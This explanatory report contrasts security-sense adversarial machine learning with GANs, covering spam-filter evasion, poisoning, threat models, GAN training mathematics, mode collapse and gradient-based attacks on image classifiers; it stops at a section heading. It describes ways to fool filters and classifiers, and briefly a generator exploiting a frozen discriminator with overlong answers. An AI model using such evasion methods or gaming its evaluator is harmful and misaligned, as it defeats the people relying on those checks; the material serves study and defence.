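# Adversarial machine learning: how attackers differ from the adversaries in generative adversarial networks

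## What "adversarial" means, and how a model is trained and used

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The attackers are people, such as spammers who reword a message until a filter lets it through. The word "adversarial" also appears in the name of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing artificial images and other data that Ian Goodfellow, Jean Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable values. Unlike a spammer, who controls only one side and wants the filter to fail, the developer of a GAN controls both networks and trains them against each other in the hope of producing a better model.

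Knowing how developers build and use a model makes the difference easier to follow, because those are the steps an attacker can target.

### A spam filter from first data to retraining

The developer of a spam filter starts by collecting several thousand emails and asking people to label each one as spam or as legitimate mail, which spam researchers call "ham". The developer sets some of the emails aside for later testing and uses the rest as training data.

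A simple way to turn a message into numbers is to go through a fixed vocabulary and write 1 for each word that occurs in the message and 0 for each word that does not. The filter has one weight for each word in the vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words present in the message and converts the total, s, into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights are the model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. Before training they are all zero, so every message gets p = 0.5.

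Training requires a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an output is. For this kind of filter, the usual loss is −log p if the message is spam and −log(1 − p) if it is ham, so a confident wrong answer has a large loss and a confident right answer has a loss near zero. At p = 0.5 the loss is 0.69.

The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Here it is p − y for every word in the message, where y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and zero for every absent word. For a spam message containing "prize" and "click", the gradient for both words is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so raising either weight would lower the loss. The training program moves each weight a step against the gradient. With a step size of 1, both weights rise to 0.5, the total becomes 1, p becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The program repeats this over all the training messages, usually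 many times. A large neural network may have billions of weights instead of one per word, but its developers train it with the same kind of step.

Some learned filters don't use gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses one of them, SpamBayes, as a case study. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in ham. It then combines the scores as if the words were independent and uses two thresholds to classify the email as spam, ham or "unsure". The steps before and after learning are the same as for a model trained with gradients.

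Once the weights have settled, the developer runs the filter on the test messages set aside earlier and counts the errors. If there are few enough, the filter starts making predictions about live mail. Mail changes over time, so the developer also retrains the filter at intervals on newer messages, often with labels from users who have clicked a "report spam" button. The whole sequence of collection, training, testing, prediction and retraining is called the pipeline. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, draws it as a chain in which training data X lead to learned parameters θ, which the model uses to turn a new input x into an output ŷ. An attacker can tamper with X, study θ, or choose x.

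A low error rate on the test messages suggests a low error rate on future mail only if future mail resembles the test messages. Statisticians call this condition independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) examples, meaning that each example is drawn separately from the same distribution. A distribution describes how often each kind of example occurs. If the condition holds, a filter that gets 1% of its test messages wrong will get about 1% of live messages wrong too.

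The assumption can fail even when no one is attacking the model. Goodfellow used his phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag and gave the picture to a then state-of-the-art vision model, which returned only the tag "material". Test sets tend to contain cleaner and more typical pictures than people take.

An attacker deliberately breaks both parts of the assumption. Suppose training has given the filter weights of +2 for "prize", +1 for "click" and −2 each for "agenda" and "minutes". A message containing the first two words has a total of 3, which gives p = 0.95, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "agenda" and "minutes" at the bottom, the total drops to −1 and p to 0.27, and the filter lets the message through. Few people write such messages by accident, so the test set contained hardly any, and live mail no longer follows the same distribution. In *So Far, So Good*, an essay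 on the filters then coming into use, Graham (2003) already saw spammers attempting this. Graham wrote that they could get past such a filter only by using more good words or fewer bad ones. The tricks were failing at the time, and Graham's filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

Messages stop being independent once the spammer finds one that gets past the filter, because the spammer then sends it to everybody. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack". A filter with excellent average accuracy over all possible messages may still misclassify every copy of this one. Retraining makes the problem worse because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a system designed for drifting data that keeps learning from them gives an attacker repeated chances to influence what it learns.

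### What the field covers

Huang and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". They divide this into designing learning algorithms that can resist attack and studying what attackers can and cannot do. They compare it to chess, where a player with a good plan must still anticipate the opponent's reply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the nearest thing to an official vocabulary. In its March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define the field as the study of attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems" and the design of systems that can withstand them. For most purposes this covers the same work as the 2011 definition, but it begins with the attacks rather than the defender's algorithms.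 The NIST glossary defines the field's name as the attacks themselves.

NIST's wording is more useful for deciding what falls outside the field. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design or implementation flaws, including inaccuracy, that cause failures when nobody is attacking. For example, they would exclude a spam filter that blocks a wedding invitation because it has seen too few of them. They also leave attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform a model runs on, to existing computer security classifications. Adversarial machine learning therefore covers writing messages to make the filter learn the wrong thing, but not stealing the mail server's password to switch the filter off.

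An adversarial example is an input altered or chosen on purpose to make a trained model go wrong. The same input can be an accident or an attack, depending on the intention behind it. For example, Goodfellow's apple photograph looks like any user's odd snapshot, but Goodfellow had looked for a setting that would fool the model and therefore counts it as an adversarial example.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), an initial public draft of a successor to its March 2025 vocabulary, with comments due by 18 December. NIST's announcement (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on "agentic SI systems" and ways to mitigate them. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaces AI throughout, and agentic systems are ones that take actions on a user's behalf. The draft also adds an index of attacks on these systems. There is no sign of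 a new definition of the field in the announcement or the abstract, which matches the 2025 abstract except for the name of the publication series and the change from AI to SI. However, an abstract is weak evidence about definitions, and the text may still change after comments, so the March 2025 definition is the one to rely on for now.

### The order of moves

Huang and colleagues describe the contest as a game between a defender and an attacker. The order of the moves matters.

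1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data, A(train), and another for corrupting the evaluation data, A(eval). The attacker may know H when making these choices.
3. The defender gathers training data that A(train) has contaminated, and H produces a model, f, from them.
4. The defender gathers evaluation data that A(eval) has contaminated, and compares the prediction f makes for each example with the true answer.

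"Evaluation" here includes the filter's everyday use as well as its testing. The defender wants an algorithm that predicts well whatever procedures the attacker picks, and the attacker wants procedures that make it predict badly. The game covers a single round of training, but if the developer retrains the filter every week, the attacker gets a new round every week.

Some attackers can use only one of the two procedures. If A(train) is unavailable, the attacker cannot influence f, and Huang and colleagues call the attack exploratory. The best-known exploratory attack is evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a trained model. Probing a filter to learn about its training data is also exploratory. If A(train) is available, the attack is causative, which most researchers now call poisoning. The spammers Huang and colleagues knew of mostly used evasion, either disguising the words that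 marked a message as spam or adding harmless ones.

Defence would be much easier if the attacker had to move first. Goodfellow notes that the defender can then train on the attacks and usually wins. His example is CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors. The person trying to fool the machine had to choose a style of distortion beforehand, and neural networks have been able to read text CAPTCHAs since 2013. When the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and design a new attack against it. Goodfellow considered this the main reason the problem remained unsolved in 2018.

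A full description of the game also states what each side is trying to minimize. For the defender, this is normally an error rate. The training loss is only a stand-in for the errors the developer cares about, and it has to be smooth so that the training program can compute gradients. The attacker's goal need not be the exact opposite of the defender's. In game theory, games in which one side gains exactly what the other loses are called minimax games, and people often assume that every adversarial setting is one. Goodfellow's counterexample is an intruder at a building with face recognition at the door. The operator wants the system to identify everybody correctly, while the intruder benefits only from being mistaken for one of the few people who have access. Many of the errors that would count against the operator therefore don't help the intruder.

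### Threat models

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. A claim that a filter or other defence is secure means little without one, because security depends on the attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property of the system that the attack violates. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs that serve the attacker's ends, such as letting spam into the inbox. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. For example, an attacker can make a spam filter block so many legitimate messages that the user turns it off. Huang and colleagues imagine a business owner who uses the same method to keep customers' orders from reaching a competitor. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data, which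 for a mail filter means other people's mail. For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

Attackers' goals also vary in breadth. A targeted attacker focuses on one or a few messages, while an indiscriminate attacker accepts any error of the right type. Huang and colleagues treat breadth as a continuous scale.

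Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to find out how a system would perform in the worst case, and because a defence that relies on attackers' ignorance may fail once they learn how it works. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, except perhaps the answers the model gives. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for instance, know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

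Goodfellow complained in 2018 that researchers were using "black box" inconsistently, for very different amounts of access. A black-box attacker may or may not be able to send trial inputs, and may see only the filter's verdict or also the probability p behind it. An attacker who sees p fall from 0.95 to 0.90 after adding a word learns that the word helps, while one who sees only "spam" both times learns much less. Papers on black-box attacks should specify which kind of access they assume, and readers should compare the access before the methods when two papers report very different success rates.

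Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have. The right-hand column below shows each one applied to the spam filter.

| Capability | What it means | With a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes some training examples | Sending mail that the developer will collect for retraining |
| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Supplying a ready-made filter with a hidden trigger in it |
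| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Rewording a spam message before sending it |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels of training examples | Writing a message that the recipient will label |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the learning program or a library it uses | Slipping a change into an open-source package the developer installs |
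| Query access | The attacker submits inputs and receives predictions | Mailing trial messages to an account on the same service |

Unlike the other items on the list, "label limit" names something the attacker lacks. It is included because it distinguishes poisoning in which the attacker can mislabel examples from a harder kind in which other people choose every label. An ordinary spammer has testing data control and some query access from the start. If the developer retrains on users' mail, the spammer also has some training data control, though the developer may not realize that retraining grants it.

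### From spam to images

Vassilev and colleagues trace the subject back to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which they list as an early instance of evasion, although Kearns and Li were concerned with malicious errors in training examples. Spammers were the first steady source of attacks. At a conference at MIT in early 2004, John Graham-Cumming, the author of the mail filter POPFile, described an experiment that Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) relays from a BBC report. He mailed himself the same message 10,000 times, each time adding a fixed number of random words. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which gradually learned the best words to add. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*, which treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent who adapts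 to it. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Marco Barreno and colleagues, sorted attacks by influence, violation and specificity, a scheme that Huang and colleagues later extended to privacy.

Adversarial machine learning became much more widely known from 2013 through work on image classifiers. That year, Battista Biggio and colleagues and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently used gradients to find inputs that a model gets wrong. Szegedy's group showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Goodfellow plausibly attributes the timing to improvements in image classifiers. Until about 2013, they made so many mistakes on ordinary pictures that researchers had little interest in finding another. Once classifiers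 matched people on several standard tests, researchers wanted to explain the mistakes that no person would make.

### One name for two things

GANs appeared the next year. In the 2014 paper that introduced them, Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people had sometimes confused GANs with adversarial examples. They answer that adversarial examples are "not a mechanism for training a generative model" and serve mainly to show that neural networks behave in strange ways. The vocabulary added to the confusion, since Goodfellow had also coined "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper by Szegedy's group. The GAN paper also uses the word "adversary" for the discriminator, the network that tries to tell real data from generated data. A reader coming from computer security might well have expected the adversary to be the generator, which produces the fake data.

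By 2017 the longer phrase, "adversarial machine learning", was ambiguous too. TWIML's newsletter *Oh so Adversarial, Part I* warned that it could refer to attacks or to networks trained against each other. Some researchers wanted it to cover both. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) contrasted traditional machine learning, which looks for the minimum of one function, with adversarial machine learning, which looks for an equilibrium between players. The examples were board games, GANs, and an email service facing a spammer. The abstract of Goodfellow's (2018) talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, states this broad usage most clearly: two or more players each adjust their own parameters to reduce their own cost, in competition with the others. Goodfellow (2019), an invited talk with the same title at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, surveyed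 "adversarial techniques" in several areas of research, but its abstract doesn't define the term.

Others preferred a narrower label. In the talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2019) followed the title slide with a corrected one that reads "Adversarial (Examples in) Machine Learning". NIST's glossary describes GANs as a framework in which two networks compete in a zero-sum game. Its separate entry for adversarial machine learning covers only attacks.

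The broad usage has some basis, since game theory applies to both cases. But the 2018 abstract divides the games into two groups. In a GAN, the designer "contrives" the competition for a useful side effect, whereas the conflict between spammers and spam detectors is real. For anyone who has to protect a system, that difference matters more than the shared mathematics, because a real conflict has no designer who can call it off.

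The rest of this report uses "adversarial machine learning" in the security sense that Huang and colleagues and NIST give it. An "attacker" is a person or group outside the developer's control who tries to make a system fail or leak information, never one of the networks in a GAN. A developer who attacks their own model to improve it is using a "simulated attacker". "Adversarial training" means training a model on such attacks, although the TWIML newsletter, like many papers of its time, uses the phrase for GANs.

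## How the two networks in a GAN train each other

The developer of a GAN has examples, such as photographs of faces, and wants a program that makes new ones from the same distribution. The hard part is measuring how closely the program's output matches that distribution. In Le Random's interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), Goodfellow describes how some fellow students in 2014 planned to compare real and artificial pictures by their average brightness, then by the correlation between every pair of pixels, then by the product of every triplet. Even a small picture has too many triplets to fit in a computer's memory. Goodfellow suggested letting a second neural network learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand of them. The students objected that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop. He tried it that night anyway, and the program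 produced recognizable handwritten digits on its first run.

One network, the discriminator, takes a sample, x, and returns D(x), an estimate of the probability that the sample is real. The other, the generator, takes random noise, z, and returns an artificial sample, G(z).

### One training step

The training program that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 repeats the following steps many thousands of times.

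1. The program draws a batch of noise values and a batch of real examples. The generator turns each noise value into an artificial sample.
2. The discriminator returns a probability for every sample, and the program adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise log D(x) for the real samples and log(1 − D(G(z))) for the artificial ones. This is the spam filter's loss with the sign reversed and with "real" and "artificial" in place of "spam" and "ham". The developer can have the program do this k times before moving on. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice.
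3. The program draws fresh noise, and the generator makes new samples from it. The program works out how the discriminator's output would change if each number in a sample, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. It then works out how those numbers would change if each of the generator's parameters changed. Multiplying the two and adding up gives the gradient for the generator.
4. The program adjusts the generator's parameters to lower log(1 − D(G(z))) and leaves the discriminator alone.

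A GAN that produces single numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The noise follows a bell curve with the same spread, centred on 0, and the generator has one parameter, θ, which it adds to the noise. For each number x, the discriminator computes wx + c and converts the result into a probability, D, as the spam filter does. θ, w and c all start at zero, so D is 0.5 for every number.

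If the real value is 4 and the artificial value is 0.5, the gradient for w is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, and the gradient for c is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.175. The discriminator's output is then 0.67 for the real value and 0.52 for the artificial one. If the next noise value is 0.3, D is 0.51 for the resulting sample. The generator's loss falls by 0.51 × 0.175 ≈ 0.09 for each unit by which the sample increases. Raising θ raises the sample by the same amount, so with the same step size, θ rises from 0 to 0.009.

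That is a tiny move toward the real value, 4. The generator's half of the calculation used only the slope of the discriminator, never the real value itself. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, because training does not copy pieces of the real examples directly into the generator's parameters.

### Where training should end

A single quantity, the value function, describes both halves of the step:

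V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, taken over real data in the first term and over noise in the second. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it, which makes this a minimax game. p_data(x) is how often x occurs in the real data, and p_g(x) is how often the generator produces it.

Goodfellow and colleagues first hold the generator fixed and look for the best discriminator. Each x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the value. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data/D − p_g/(1 − D), and setting it to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

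D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Substituting the optimal discriminator D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The generator therefore reaches the lowest possible value, −log 4 or about −1.386, only when p_g = p_data. At that point D* is 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

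Suppose that 80% of the pictures in a data set show cats and 20% show dogs, while the generator makes equal numbers of each. The optimal discriminator then gives these outputs:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the real data, p_data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the generator's output, p_g | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal discriminator, D* | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| Density ratio, D*/(1 − D*) | 1.6 | 0.4 |

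The real data is 80% cats and 20% dogs, while the generator produces half of each. The density ratio p_data/p_g is therefore 1.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs, so the generator should make more cats and fewer dogs. With the optimal discriminator, the value is 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 = −1.285. If the generator moves to 60% cats, the discriminator's optimal outputs become 0.571 for cats and 0.333 for dogs, and the value falls to −1.338. At 80% cats, the generator matches the real data, both outputs are 0.5, and the value is −1.386.

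However, a value of −1.386 during training indicates a good generator only if the discriminator is as good as it can be. An untrained discriminator that returns 0.5 for every input gives the same value whatever the generator produces.

The theory has another gap. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches the optimum if the discriminator becomes optimal in every round and the program adjusts p_g directly in small enough steps. The cat and dog example adjusts p_g directly, but a real training program adjusts a network's parameters, which change p_g in complicated ways. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge in the 2014 paper that their proofs don't apply to that case.

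### The discriminator as a teacher

Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, regards the density ratio as central to the method. He writes that researchers call GANs adversarial because game theory suits them, but that the discriminator estimates this ratio and then passes it to the generator. He therefore considers the discriminator more like a teacher than an opponent, because it shows the generator where its samples fall short.

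Goodfellow's analogies have moved in the same direction. In 2014 he compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, but in the 2025 interview he compared them to an artist and an art critic who judges only realism. He still uses the older language in the tutorial, where he hopes that one technique will help the discriminator "resist attack by the generator".

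An optimal discriminator supplies both the direction and the size of the error. According to *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the gradient of such a discriminator's logit with respect to the sample equals the gradient of log p_data minus the gradient of log p_g. The logit is the discriminator's total before its conversion into a probability (wx + c in the small GAN above). In that GAN, the difference between the gradients is 4 − θ for every x. The slope should therefore be 4 at the start, which pushes every artificial number upwards, and should shrink to zero as θ approaches 4.

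In practice, discriminators are not optimal. After one step, the slope in the small GAN was 0.175, which has the right sign but is much too small. In a large network, the slope may also be in the wrong direction.

### How developers help the losing network

An excellent discriminator can also leave the generator with almost nothing to learn from. The generator's original loss is log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a sample being real. The gradient of this loss with respect to the discriminator's logit has size D, so the generator gets its weakest signal when its samples are worst. Early in training, for example, the discriminator may give a poor sample a probability of 0.01, and the gradient is then only 0.01.

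Goodfellow and colleagues already had a remedy in 2014, which was to replace the generator's loss with −log D. The gradient of this loss has size 1 − D, or 0.99 in this case. Both losses push the generator in the same direction and have the same fixed point. In the small GAN with θ = 0, the optimal discriminator gives an artificial value of 0 a probability of about 0.0003 of being real. The gradient at that value is 0.0013 with the original loss and 4.0 with the replacement.

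The only reason the tutorial gives for the replacement loss is that each player should have a strong gradient when it is "losing". With this loss, the game is no longer zero-sum, so a single value function can't describe it. Developers adopted the loss anyway, and *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) still uses it to train a fast image generator.

The opposite problem occurs when the discriminator becomes overconfident and its gradients become very large. One-sided label smoothing addresses this by lowering the target for real samples from 1 to a value such as 0.9, so that the training loss penalizes extreme logits. The optimal outputs for cats and dogs then fall from 0.615 and 0.286 to 0.554 and 0.257, and their ratio stays the same. The target for artificial samples has to stay at 0. If the developer raised it to 0.1, the discriminator would score above 0 samples that the generator makes often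 but that never occur in the real data, and the generator would learn to keep making them.

Developers can also change how often each network learns. Goodfellow doubted in 2016 that this was necessary. The discriminator's estimate of the density ratio is correct only when the discriminator is optimal, so he thought "it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator", provided the generator's loss still has a usable gradient. Training the discriminator for several steps per generator step should then help, but he found that it usually made no clear difference and recommended one step for each network.

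Many current developers control the pace of the networks' training anyway. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) updates the discriminator only every ninth iteration. It sets the weight on the adversarial loss to zero at first, 0.2 from epoch 21 and 0.8 from epoch 101 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) leaves the adversarial loss off for the first 5,000 steps, then weights it according to the size of its gradient relative to that of another loss. These networks also learn to reconstruct images, so the delay may mainly keep the discriminator from disrupting that task before it has learned anything useful.

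More direct evidence comes from language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that learned to tell their answers from GPT-5-Chat's. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7 to 50.8. Without preliminary training for the discriminator, the model reached only 49.0. That fits Goodfellow's view, since the preliminary training makes the discriminator more accurate. But a 3-billion-parameter generator scored lower when trained with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator (47.8) than with a 3-billion-parameter one (48.9), which suggests that balance between the two networks can matter.

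### In what sense the networks cooperate

Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements and non-cooperative if each acts alone, so a GAN is non-cooperative. Franci and Grammatico (2020), in *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks*, treat training as the search for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of settings at which neither network can reduce its own loss by changing alone. They mention that the players can be seen as cooperative because they share information, but they define the solution using only each player's separate loss. In the zero-sum version, one network's loss is the negative of the other's.

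Goodfellow was equally cautious, writing that the cooperative view had so far led to no particular change in the mathematics. The result from Peng and colleagues does little to change that, because it follows from the optimal discriminator of 2014. They even apply the adversarial description to a training method that has no explicit discriminator.

Unlike a teacher that a developer could train once and freeze, the discriminator has to keep training as the generator changes. In the example of cats and dogs, a discriminator frozen at 0.615 for cats and 0.286 for dogs always scores cats higher, so the generator reduces its loss by making only cats.

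Chi and colleagues tried the same thing with language models. When the discriminator was frozen, the generator learned within about 300 steps to earn high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The generator's updates exploit any weakness in the discriminator, so the opposition between the losses affects training in practice. A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), shows that the discriminator's scores depend on which of the generator's answers it learned from, and adds persistent comparisons to steady the scores.

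The two networks have opposed losses, but "cooperative" is still a fair description of the developer's project, which has a single purpose. The training program passes the discriminator's exact gradient to the generator at every step, and the discriminator cannot block it. The developer also changes the losses when one network falls behind, whereas a mail provider does not adjust its filter to help spammers. Finally, the developer hopes that the discriminator will end up with an output of 1/2, unable to tell real data from artificial data, while a bank wants its counterfeit detector to keep working.

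### Mode collapse and failure to converge

GAN training often goes wrong without anyone trying to make it fail. The best-known fault is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the data. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as cats or dogs in the example. Goodfellow and colleagues warned about this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and advised against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may give all its pictures the same colours or show the same dog from several angles.

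In a training set of 80% cats and 20% dogs, the two networks can cycle. When the generator makes only cats, the optimal discriminator gives cats a 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 probability of being real and dogs a probability of 1. The generator can then lower its loss by switching entirely to dogs. The discriminator updates to 1 for cats and 0.17 for dogs, and the generator switches back. Each update improves the loss of the network that makes it, but the generator never reaches the 80/20 mixture.

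Goodfellow traces mode collapse, in which the generator produces too narrow a range of samples, to the order of minimizing over the generator and maximizing over the discriminator. The proof in "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) assumes that the discriminator responds as well as possible to whichever generator is chosen. If the discriminator is fixed first, the generator's best response is to turn every noise value into the sample the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Alternating or simultaneous gradient steps don't clearly favour either order.

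Training may also fail to settle when mode collapse cannot occur. Goodfellow's example is a game with V = xy, in which one player lowers V by changing x and the other raises it by changing y. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. With infinitely small steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. If both players take steps of 0.1 at once, the squared distance grows by 1% each time, and after 100 steps the point is 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start.

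Better losses help with both problems. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue that the classic loss permits mode collapse because the discriminator only has to separate real samples from artificial ones. If one boundary separates them all, the generator can move every artificial sample just across it without covering most of the data. Their loss compares each artificial sample with a real one, which in effect places a boundary near every real sample. They also penalize steep slopes in the discriminator, so that it stops changing the generator once the two distributions match.

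On a test set with 1,000 equally common modes, the classic loss with these penalties covered 693 modes and the paired loss covered all 1,000. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues prove that their method converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium, even with a penalty on only one kind of sample, real or artificial. In the experiment, however, training diverged early when only the slope on real samples was penalized, and it was stable only with both penalties. The experiment is the better guide because nobody starts training near the equilibrium.

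In 2026 Li and colleagues found a slower kind of failure. Their discriminator examined images through a random mixture of features that stayed the same throughout training. The generator improved quickly and then got worse. By then the discriminator separated real from generated images by a wide margin, but the margin fell to about zero when the researchers switched to a new mixture. The two networks had adapted to each other and to that particular mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

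### Where developers still use GANs

Goodfellow says in the 2025 interview that GANs are no longer the state of the art, largely because of the extra network his fellow students had objected to. Diffusion models replaced them as the leading way to generate images. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it step by step, which it learns to do by predicting the noise added to real pictures during training. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach with stable training, broad coverage of the data's modes and flexible control over the output.

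Diffusion models are slower than GANs. A GAN makes a picture in one pass through the generator, while the original diffusion method took 1,000 passes and later versions still need dozens. Developers therefore use distillation, which trains a fast model to reproduce in one or a few passes what a slower model does in many. A discriminator often helps train the fast model by comparing that model's pictures with real ones or with the slow model's. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN losses as widely used for this purpose. The paper's discriminator is largely a frozen copy of a diffusion model, with small trainable parts on top.

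In most such systems, the adversarial loss supplements another loss, but Li and colleagues showed that it can be enough on its own. They used it to turn SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator. The generator scored 11.03 on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. This was a better score than that of the slower original SDXL. The generator also matched the best score of a leading rival method with about a ninth of the computing time.

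Peng and colleagues explain why combining an adversarial loss with a second loss may still be worthwhile. Distillation methods usually add noise to the images before the discriminator compares them. With too much noise, real and artificial images look alike, and the generator gets no useful feedback from the discriminator. With very little, the images are so easy to separate that the discriminator can memorize particular examples, which encourages mode collapse. In their tests with an adversarial loss alone, leaving out the lowest 30% of the noise range worsened FID from 2.43 to 9.98. They used a second loss mainly for the noisier images and reached an FID of 1.39 in one step on ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their scores can't be compared with those for SDXL because the test sets differ.

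Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, identify two main places where text-to-image systems still use adversarial losses. These are distillation and the autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and then reconstructs them. Many diffusion models generate the code instead of the pixels, and a discriminator trained alongside the autoencoder reduces blur in the reconstructed image.

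Lin and colleagues add a third use, improving a finished diffusion model without making it faster. Two models that generate pixels directly produced too little fine detail. Further training with an adversarial loss improved one model's FID from 33.27 to 28.59 and raised a measure of coverage from 0.361 to 0.406, compared with the same amount of further training without that loss. The pictures therefore became sharper without mode collapse. Two models that generate codes, which a decoder turns into pixels, did not improve comparably, probably because the discriminator's gradient then has less influence on fine detail.

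Discriminators now also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from scores. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score generated images. Its four-step generator beat the original 40-step version of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 image model on a test of how well images match their prompts.

For language models, the reward also provides a way to train the generator when the discriminator's gradient can't reach it. Text consists of separate words, and a program can't change a word slightly to see how the discriminator's output moves, so the gradient can't pass back through the sample. In 2016 Goodfellow listed reinforcement learning as a possible way round this, and Chi and colleagues used it. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on one set of prompts, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. But its answers were about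 a third longer, and a judge that favours length could account for so small a lead. Human judges compared the trained models only with versions trained in other ways or not at all. In nearly all of these comparisons, they preferred the new models more than half the time.

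## How an attacker finds an input that a trained model gets wrong

A GAN's generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to each pixel. An attacker can calculate the same kind of gradient for a classifier that somebody else has trained, and use it to alter the picture, usually to raise the classifier's loss. This kind of attack, called evasion, differs from training because it does not change the classifier's parameters.

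Let x be a picture, y its correct label and d the attacker's change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attack as a search for the change that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximize L(θ, x + d, y) over all d in S

S is the set of permitted changes. For pictures, researchers usually let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount, ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most digital pictures store 256 levels of brightness, so an ε of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction.

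An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, t, lowers L(θ, x + d, t) instead. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) fixed the wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Finding the exact minimum is generally infeasible for a neural network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong answer. This method found a suitable change for every picture they tried. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel made one network get every digit wrong, although it normally misread fewer than 2% of test digits.

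### One step and many steps

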